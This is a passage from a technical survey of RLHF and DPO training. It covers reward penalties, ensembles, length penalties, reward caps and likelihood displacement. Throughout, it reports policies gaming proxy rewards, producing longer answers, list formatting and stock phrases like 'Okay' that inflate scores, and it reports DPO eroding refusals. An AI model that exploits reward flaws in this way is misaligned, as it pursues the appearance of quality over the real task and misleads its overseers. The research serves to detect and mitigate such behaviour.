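In practice, the choice of method may still matter a good deal. He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger Qwen model supplying the rewards and GPT-4-Turbo judging the results. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression, recasts the objective as weighted supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own samples. On average, it won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model, against 85.2% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and 78.8% for PPO. Most of the lead came from summarisation. On harmlessness, the win rates were 85.8% against 85.5%. With newer models and GPT-5.1 as the judge, the new method averaged 82.6% and the best alternative 76.7%.

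They also report a better trade-off between reward and KL, but this is weaker evidence because the plots measure KL from the moving reference for their own method and from a fixed reference for the baselines. A policy can stay close to a reference that follows it and still end up far from where it started.

The tests with different values of α support keeping some weight on the initial policy, π_0. Lower values improved measured performance and lengthened the answers. At α = 0, where nothing keeps the policy close to π_0, the answers became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked an end-of-answer token.

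## Bonuses and penalties added to the reward

The KL penalty discourages every kind of drift in the policy. A designer who suspects a particular fault in the proxy reward can change the reward itself, lowering it for answers that look suspect or raising it for answers that training should favour. The effect depends on both the size of the change and β.

### What a bonus is worth

Suppose the designer adds an amount b to the reward of answer y and nothing to answer y′. In the exact solution, π ∝ π_ref exp(r/β), the bonus multiplies the weight of y by exp(b/β). As in DPO, Z(x) cancels when the two answers are compared:

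new π(y|x)/π(y′|x) = exp(b/β) × old π(y|x)/π(y′|x).

A bonus of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds of y against y′ by about 7.4 at β = 0.1, but by only 1.5 at β = 0.5. Comparing two bonus sizes requires knowing the β used with each. A penalty is a negative b. If a class of answers earns the same bonus, the formula applies to the odds of that class against all other answers. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward has no effect.

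Adding a bonus b to the reward is also equivalent to changing the reference policy from π_ref to one proportional to π_ref exp(b/β). An answer that is a million times less likely under the reference policy than another answer with the same reward needs a bonus of β log 10⁶ to become equally likely after fine-tuning. This bonus is 1.4 at β = 0.1 and 6.9 at β = 0.5.

In the toy problem with c scored at 2 and β = 0.5, answer c took 55% of the probability. A penalty of 1 on c divides its odds by 7.4 and cuts its share to 14%. The average true reward rises from 0.39 to 0.74, exceeding the reference policy's 0.675, which no choice of β could do. The penalty is half as large as the error it corrects, but it does better than any general limit on drift because it applies specifically to the overrated answer. In practice, the designer does not know which answers the reward model overrates.

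### Subtracting uncertainty

An ordinary reward model outputs a single score with no indication of how reliable it is. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the problem with two answers, one of which scores slightly higher but with much greater uncertainty. RLHF and DPO treat the estimate as exact and favour the higher-scoring answer.

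The usual remedy is an ensemble. The designer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and looks at how far their scores for an answer differ. The members should agree where the data settle the score and scatter where each has to extrapolate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

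- the mean of the scores;
- the lowest score;
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from a single formula. They give each answer a distribution p of possible rewards instead of one number. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of β KL(Q‖p). The reward in the worst case is

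r_pess = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This tends to the mean when β is large and to the lowest score when β is small. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose five reward models agree on a and b in the toy problem but score c at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rules then assign c these rewards:

| β | Mean | Exact formula | Mean − variance/(2β) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
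| 2 | 2 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.16 | −8 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, using the mean again gives c 55% of the probability, while the exact formula gives it 9% and the lowest score gives it 2%. At β = 0.1 the variance rule is badly wrong, because it gives c a score of about −8 and no member of the ensemble scores c anywhere near that. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, since a handful of models is too few to estimate the finer shape of p. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

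The derivation by Hahami and colleagues would also set λ to 1/(2β), where β is the KL weight, so the designer would not have to tune it. They offer no experiment to support this value, and the values used in practice have been far from it. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01, for which the rule gives λ = 50, and they report a PPO run with λ = 0.1. Hahami and colleagues concede that λ need not be tied to β, and that tuning it freely may compensate for badly calibrated variances.

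Comparisons do not fix the reward's overall level, so the variance and the lowest score across an ensemble may reflect only arbitrary offsets between its members. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, avoid this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every member's scores towards the same zero point.

### How well ensembles work

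Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained proxies in groups of five on 46,000 prompts and optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters. For some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-n sampling at n = 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score still led to over-optimisation, but using its lowest score or a variance penalty did not.

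Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to stop it, which lowered the gold reward considerably. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. On noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean reward, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards answers that some members scored too highly.

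Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

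Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries with best-of-n sampling, the largest single reward models reached an average win rate of 85.3% over the initial policy. Ensembles of five reached 87.3% when the members shared a pretraining run and 90% when they came from separate runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The reinforcement-learning runs showed more over-optimisation when PaLM 2, a separate language model, was the judge.

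The two teams disagree about how to combine the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked worse overall and that taking the mean worked best or nearly best, though more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules had the clearest advantage when they added label noise. Such rules probably help most when the individual reward models are unreliable.

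Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs much less, in which all members share one encoder, each has its own linear output layer, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Members that share this much are likely to make many of the same mistakes, judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence.

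### Errors that every member shares

If all five reward models in the toy problem score c at 2, the variance is zero and the lowest score is 2, so every rule returns the faulty reward unchanged.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in their most diverse ensembles. In dialogue, roughly 50% of answers were written as lists, up from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. They argue that these errors occur because ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where optimisation takes the policy, even though they estimate it well near the boundary between good and bad answers.

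Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much correlated errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of further models with the same correlation would be worth more than two.

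Afrin and Shihab also prove that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If the true quality of each answer y rises by h(y) and every model's error on that answer falls by the same amount, the scores don't change, and neither does any statistic computed from them. Only information from outside the ensemble, such as the output of a program that verifies answers, can distinguish the two situations. Noise in the outside check looks just like a shared error, so they propose using two checks with independent errors.

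Drawing the members from different model families doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average log-probability that four evaluator models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, gave to the word "Yes". Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first and later fell while the average reward kept rising. These evaluators were not preference reward models, and a policy can raise an average by exploiting one member's mistake, so the four may not all have shared the same flaw.

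### Adding uncertainty in online training

In online training, the penalty for uncertainty can become a bonus. The optimistic counterpart of Hahami and colleagues' formula is β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which equals μ + σ²/(2β) for a normal distribution. With scores for c from 0 to 4 and β = 0.5, this formula gives c a reward of 3.27 and 94% of the probability.

That would be a disaster offline, but online, new comparisons would soon correct the scores for c and bring the reward models closer together, which would shrink the bonus. If c had turned out to be the best answer, the bonus would have led the policy to find it much sooner. The optimistic reward fitting of Mei and colleagues is meant to have the same effect without an ensemble.

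The experimental support for subtracting ensemble uncertainty comes from offline training. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles bring similar gains online, and Hahami and colleagues do not test the optimistic formula. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Gleave and Irving (2022) used ensemble disagreement to choose which answers annotators should compare, but it worked no better than random choice. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected this was because all the ensemble members shared a pretrained model. Shared errors would also limit an online bonus, since a good answer that every reward model underrates would earn no bonus.

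### Length penalties

Some faults are well enough known for the designer to penalise them directly, and excessive length is the most familiar. In reinforcement learning, the designer subtracts α for each token of the answer:

E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where |y| is the number of tokens. By the odds formula, every additional token multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−α/β). With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs an extra 0.5 of reward to compensate, or its odds fall by a factor of about 150.

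Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, carry this penalty over to DPO. They follow the derivation of DPO with r − α|y| as the reward to be maximised, while annotators' preferences still depend on r alone. The result is the DPO loss with one added term:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) ).

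When the preferred answer is the longer one, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. With α = 0.01 and a difference of 50 tokens, such a pair starts training with a gradient weight of 0.38. The weight is 0.62 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter. Under ordinary DPO, both pairs start at 0.5.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia models of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and on Reddit summaries. In both datasets, the answers annotators preferred were slightly longer than those they rejected, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Ordinary DPO amplified this difference, producing answers about twice as long, many of them longer than almost anything in the data.

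The length penalty shortened answers considerably. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit is clearer between models whose answers are similar in length. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers about as long as unpenalised models with β = 0.5 did, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The penalised models had also drifted further from the reference policy in KL, so length and KL are not interchangeable as measures of drift.

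In a longer run on dialogue, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the initial model's. With the penalty, the win rate kept improving for two passes and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers little more than half as long.

The penalty does not remove the underlying length bias. On the trained policies' own answers, length still explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward, including for models trained with the penalty. This fits the finding of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues that a length penalty does not remove over-optimisation in DPO. Park and colleagues tested only one model size and two fairly small datasets.

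Language models used as judges also tend to favour long answers, which complicates these measurements. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in its answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction-following, therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Park and colleagues show that the best open-source models of the time matched strong closed models on AlpacaEval's raw win rate but fell well behind after a correction for length.

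### Caps and saturating rewards

A cap limits the reward for any high-scoring answer, so the designer does not have to know which feature of the answers is inflating the score. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO and found that lowering the cap reduced over-optimisation, much as raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 did.

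"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" recommends a smooth cap called Preference as Reward (PAR). PAR replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, and averages the result over several reference answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the reward model's probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. The PAR reward rises quickly near the start of training and flattens out near 1, so an extreme score adds little more reward than a good one.

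In the toy problem with c scored at 5 and β = 1, PAR reduces the share of c from 88% to 15%. But it doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and at β = 0.1 the share of c rises to 92%. A reward between 0 and 1 still allows an answer's odds to grow by a factor of up to exp(1/β). Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005 in their main comparison, so the limit there is e²⁰⁰, which is too large to matter in practice.

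PAR's benefit in that experiment must therefore come from how training proceeds. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable and the policy updates too aggressive. In line with this, PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

They compared PAR with other methods after one pass through about 33,000 training examples, using the length-controlled win rate against the initial model:

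| Method | Win rate | Answer length relative to initial model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reward | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Separate scores for length and quality (ODIN) | 0.0% | 4.1 |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| One reward model with the averaged weights of five (WARM) | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
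| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

The logarithm of a sigmoid had a raw win rate of 53.8%, but its apparent improvement on the initial model disappears after controlling for length. ODIN trains its quality score to be independent of length, yet it produced the longest answers. Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, which rises as the policy learns to score higher.

The table exaggerates the benefit of shaping because it shows models late in a run with a very weak KL penalty. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR makes only a limited difference at the best checkpoint of each run. It mainly lengthens the period in which a designer can safely stop training. In further tests on dialogue, PPO without shaping collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B but not for Qwen3-4B, where PAR helped less.

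### Hand-written rules as new targets

A designer can also penalise any unwanted behaviour or add a bonus for a good one. Each penalty or bonus is another proxy for what the designer wants, and the policy may satisfy it in an unintended way. For example, a policy could score well on the factual-consistency reward in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment by making fewer claims in its summaries, since it would then have fewer to get wrong.

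A penalty can also shift probability from one fault to another. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are sound, 60% exploit fault A in the reward model and 20% exploit fault B. A penalty strong enough to eliminate the answers that exploit A leaves the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, so half the answers are now sound and half exploit B. The policy has improved overall, but it exploits B more often than before.

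*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds new penalties throughout training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time. A second model checks each new answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the answer's reward. The method removes a penalty once no sampled answer triggers it.

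They tested the method, Dynalize, on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters over 200 steps of training, with separate benchmarks as the measure of quality:

| | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Creative writing, best | Creative writing, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the proxy reward ended higher without the penalties. Unlike PAR, Dynalize improved the best checkpoint as well as the last one, though scores still fell somewhat after their peak.

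The method found 20 patterns in the counselling task. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story in the creative-writing task eventually contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread the same way until a penalty explicitly targeted it. Some rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate. At the end of training, counselling replies contained on average more than four of the listed patterns without penalties and fewer than two with them.

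A rule written after a pattern has taken over may come too late, because this kind of training generates 16 answers to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from the reward of each. If 15 of them begin with "Okay", the penalty lowers the net reward of each of those by only 0.03 and raises that of the remaining answer by 0.47. If all 16 do, the penalty cancels out and training on that prompt does nothing to discourage the habit.

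Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours found with Dynalize. Training against the corrected reward model alone still led to reward hacking, and Dynalize again reached a higher benchmark score.

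## Why preferred answers can lose probability

DPO is meant to make preferred answers more likely, but their probability often falls during training, along with that of the rejected answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the dataset's preferred answers while the loss also falls. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must become more likely, and the harm depends on which ones do.

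### The gradient of the DPO loss

For one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the loss as

−β σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). The factor in front of the bracket is the weight on the pair. It equals β/2 at the start of training and approaches zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

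Both the loss and the weight depend only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. With β = 0.1, the two trained policies below have exactly the same loss:

| | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Both answers move as intended | −36 | −46 | 10 | 0.37 |
| Both answers fall | −50 | −60 | 10 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the preferred answer is about 22,000 times less likely than it was under the reference policy.

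Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination and explain why probabilities should fall more often than rise. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gives sensible example answers far more probability than meaningless text, so forgetting during further training tends to lower the probability of those answers. Once the gap between the preferred and rejected answers is wide, the pair has a weight close to zero, and the loss does almost nothing to raise their probabilities again. Ranking accuracy does not reveal the problem either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that accuracy computed from the implicit reward measures only whether the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one, which can happen while both lose probability.

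### What one comparison leaves open

In the toy problem, giving b zero probability minimises the DPO loss, regardless of how the probability is split between a and c. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that answers a 10% of the time and c 90% of the time.

Xu and colleagues use the example to prove more generally that every policy reinforcement learning could reach with a reward model fitted to the same data also minimises the DPO loss. They also prove that reinforcement learning cannot reach some policies that minimise the DPO loss. The proof relies on their version of the toy problem, in which c has a reference probability of zero. They then trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight answers, where the pairs covered only some of the answers. DPO raised the probability of some answers outside the pairs, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also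 scored such answers too highly, but the KL penalty kept PPO from producing them often.

The split between a and c therefore depends on the path of training. If the policy stores a separate score for each answer, a DPO step raises the score of a, lowers the score of b by the same amount and leaves the score of c unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that DPO does not update an answer that never appears in the data. In this set-up the probability of a can only rise, because the rate of change of log π(a) is proportional to 1 − π(a) + π(b), which is always positive. For a single pair, displacement therefore requires parameters that several answers share, which the toy problem lacks.

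### Similar answers and shared parameters

Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. To first order, a small DPO step changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

preferred answer: ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

rejected answer: ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²,

where ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. The preferred answer loses probability if the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖². Suppose the gradients have lengths of 1 and 1.2 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The preferred answer then changes by −0.08 and the rejected answer by −0.36, so the gap widens although both fall.

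*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) derives the condition under which the rejected answer loses probability but the preferred answer does not. The relative weight on the two answers must lie within a range that shrinks to nothing as their gradients become parallel. DPO fixes this weight at 1, which may fall outside the range.

The lost probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of a vector for the context, the hidden embedding, with a vector for the token, the unembedding. Let a, b and c in the toy problem stand for "No", "Never" and "Yes", and place their unembeddings on a single axis at −1, −2 and +1. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = +1, which is also the direction of "Yes". If the unembeddings stay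 fixed, the results are:

| | a ("No") | b ("Never") | c ("Yes") | π(a)/π(b) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.675 |
| Trained, separate scores | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| Trained, shared axis | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 7.4 | 0.08 |

The two trained policies have the same DPO loss at every β. On the shared axis, the probability of "No" rises slightly to 0.47, then collapses.

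For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token loses probability faster the more its unembedding aligns with that of the rejected token, and that the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings align with the difference between the two. Subtracting the rejected token's vector from the preferred token's removes much of what the two words have in common, so the difference can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

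For longer answers, they derive a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. With H_w and H_l for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of each answer,

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

The score has the same form as the condition on gradients, and a high score predicts a large fall in the preferred answer's probability. The derivation simplifies by treating the hidden embeddings as freely trainable parameters, so the score needed an empirical test.

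### Tests on single words and whole datasets

Razin and colleagues began with a task so simple that it excludes several earlier explanations. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The falls below are the largest during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable gainers |
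|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" and its variants, " No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Other researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to the number of examples or tokens, or to the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. But here it occurred even with one example and one token, and also in models trained without the supervised stage. Replacing DPO with IPO did not prevent it.

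They then ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. The ranking exactly matched how far the probability of preferred answers fell. Training on high-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on low-scoring pairs made preferred answers more likely. The rejected answer in high-scoring pairs was often the longer one, because most token embeddings have positive inner products with each other and a longer answer adds more of these products to the score.

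Pal and colleagues (2024) had attributed the fall to pairs whose texts are nearly identical, as measured by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Edit distance did not predict the fall in Razin and colleagues' tests. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to similar pairs, but means pairs with similar meanings. Similarity does seem to be a cause, but the similarity that matters is in the model's internal representations. General-purpose datasets may also contain few pairs that differ by only a word or a digit, so the tests do not rule out edit distance as a cause in mathematics, for example. If two solutions share their opening steps, the tokens in those steps cancel out of the gap, so the loss does not directly prevent their probability from falling.

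Probability also falls unevenly within an answer. Im and colleagues compared the changes token by token and traced a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability dropped sharply.

### Pushing down answers that are already unlikely

Besides similarity, a squeezing effect can cause displacement. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this effect, which comes from lowering the probability of an answer that is already unlikely under the model. For example, four answers, each with its own score, might have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. One gradient step of size 1 that lowers the log-probability of the last answer changes these to 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. The penalised answer had only one percentage point to lose, so most of the top answer's nine-point gain comes from the two middle answers. This happens because the penalty raises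 the score of every other answer in proportion to that answer's current probability.

In the three-answer problem, the push towards a cancels this side effect because both pushes act on the same three scores. In a real model, the two answers have different contexts after the first token where they differ. Only the penalty acts in the contexts that are unique to the rejected answer, and because the model's parameters are shared, it also affects predictions in other contexts.

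Lowering the probability of an unlikely answer also reduces the loss with only a small change in probability. Cutting a rejected answer from 0.02 to 0.01 widens the gap in log-probability by 0.69, whereas adding that 0.01 to a preferred answer at 0.30 widens it by only 0.03. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point that the logarithm amplifies the influence of the rejected answer.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect on Pythia-410M, a small model, using Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. Under DPO, the log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, while preferred answers lost 11.90 and rejected answers 26.35. They compared several methods, with all changes in log units:

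| Method | Gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift weakens the rejected answer's contribution to the loss for every pair. Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens it only once the rejected answer's tokens have become improbable on average. The contrast supports the squeezing explanation, since the timing of the penalty made a large difference. A smaller gap cannot be the whole reason, because extended supervised fine-tuning also produced a small gap without helping the preferred answers. These results come from one small model and 5,000 pairs, though Mouiche and Bahi report reduced squeezing on three other models.

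### A penalty that misses the unseen answers

Displacement may also follow from the DPO objective itself, apart from training dynamics. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that the DPO loss corresponds to two different problems. One is the usual KL-regularised objective. The other applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset, so moving probability to any other answer is not penalised.

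In the second problem, if some unseen answer scores at least as high as every answer in the data, the best policy cuts the probability of each answer in the data to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference value. This bound comes from the function t log t, which generates the KL divergence and has its minimum at t = 1/e, where t is the ratio of the new probability to the old. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are 1, 0.5 and 1, with β = 1. The full penalty gives probabilities of 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, while the partial penalty gives 0.17, 0.10 and 0.73. Both give the same ratio of a to b and the same DPO loss.

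Pipano and colleagues therefore recommend functions whose minimum is at t = 1 or above. They prove that this is necessary to rule out displacement in the second problem, but not that it is sufficient. Their example, SquaredPO, uses ½(log t)². They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and measured win rates against the initial model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
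| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred answers still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. The experiment doesn't isolate displacement as the cause of DPO's decline, since a loss that limits displacement may also limit other kinds of drift.

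Guo and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by splitting the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a regulariser that does not. Ordinary DPO estimates both parts from the labelled pairs, but the regulariser could cover every possible answer. If it did, and an optimal policy existed, all unseen answers would share the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability, with preferred answers above that ratio and rejected answers below it. With a single pair, the preferred answer would then have the highest ratio and must gain probability, because the ratios cannot all be below 1. Computing the full regulariser is intractable for a language model, so their practical method treats all unseen answers as one.

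These accounts are compatible with the embedding analysis. The loss allows preferred answers to lose probability, and the shared parameters and the preference pairs influence how much they lose and which answers gain probability.

### Harm to safety and accuracy

When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, displacement made the models refuse less often. They sampled two answers per prompt from Gemma-2B-IT and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to choose between answers of the same type. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no competing goal of helpfulness that could explain the drop.

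For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled answers were refusals. Training the model to prefer one refusal to another is like training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of pairs also raised it, but keeping more lowered it again. Adding a likelihood bonus for preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

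Mathematics is vulnerable for a different reason. Only a few answers to a mathematical problem are correct, so probability taken from a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one. An open-ended request has many good answers, so the same shift may do no harm. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites Pal and colleagues and three other teams who found that DPO tends to degrade performance in mathematics and reasoning.

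### A fall that accompanies better answers

We should expect preferred answers to lose some probability even when the policy improves. Averaged over answers from the reference policy, log(π/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) links the decline in implicit rewards during DPO to the choice of reference policy. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, they resemble its own samples, and their average log-probability should fall as training moves the policy away from the reference. In the toy problem with correct rewards and β = 1, the average log-ratio is −0.05 although the average true reward rises. This argument can't explain every case, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement without supervised fine-tuning.

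*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is the most direct study of how this fall relates to quality. Shi, Land and colleagues trained a closed model with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R, with 35 billion, for one pass through the data. They used UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training examples, and a private dataset of more than 100,000 covering several languages, code, safety and tool use. They tried DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings. A separate reward model estimated the probability that the trained model's answers to 433 prompts would beat those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

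Win probability was highest when preferred answers had intermediate likelihoods, not when they were most likely and rejected answers least likely. Under DPO and IPO, a very wide gap between the two likelihoods was associated with worse performance after about 1,000 steps. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Answer length did not explain the pattern, as its correlation with likelihood was weak and not statistically significant for either model.

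Within each method, models that gave preferred answers lower likelihoods produced more varied text across prompts, which Shi and colleagues measured by counting distinct word sequences. They suggest that this variety helps the model with unfamiliar prompts, up to a point. On two sets of trivia-style questions, however, scores rose with the likelihood of preferred answers, so the best likelihood for open-ended writing may be too low for recalling facts. All the win probabilities come from a reward model, which is a proxy for human preferences. The study also shows only an association across training runs, which doesn't establish that lower likelihood directly improves answers.

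### Two warning signs

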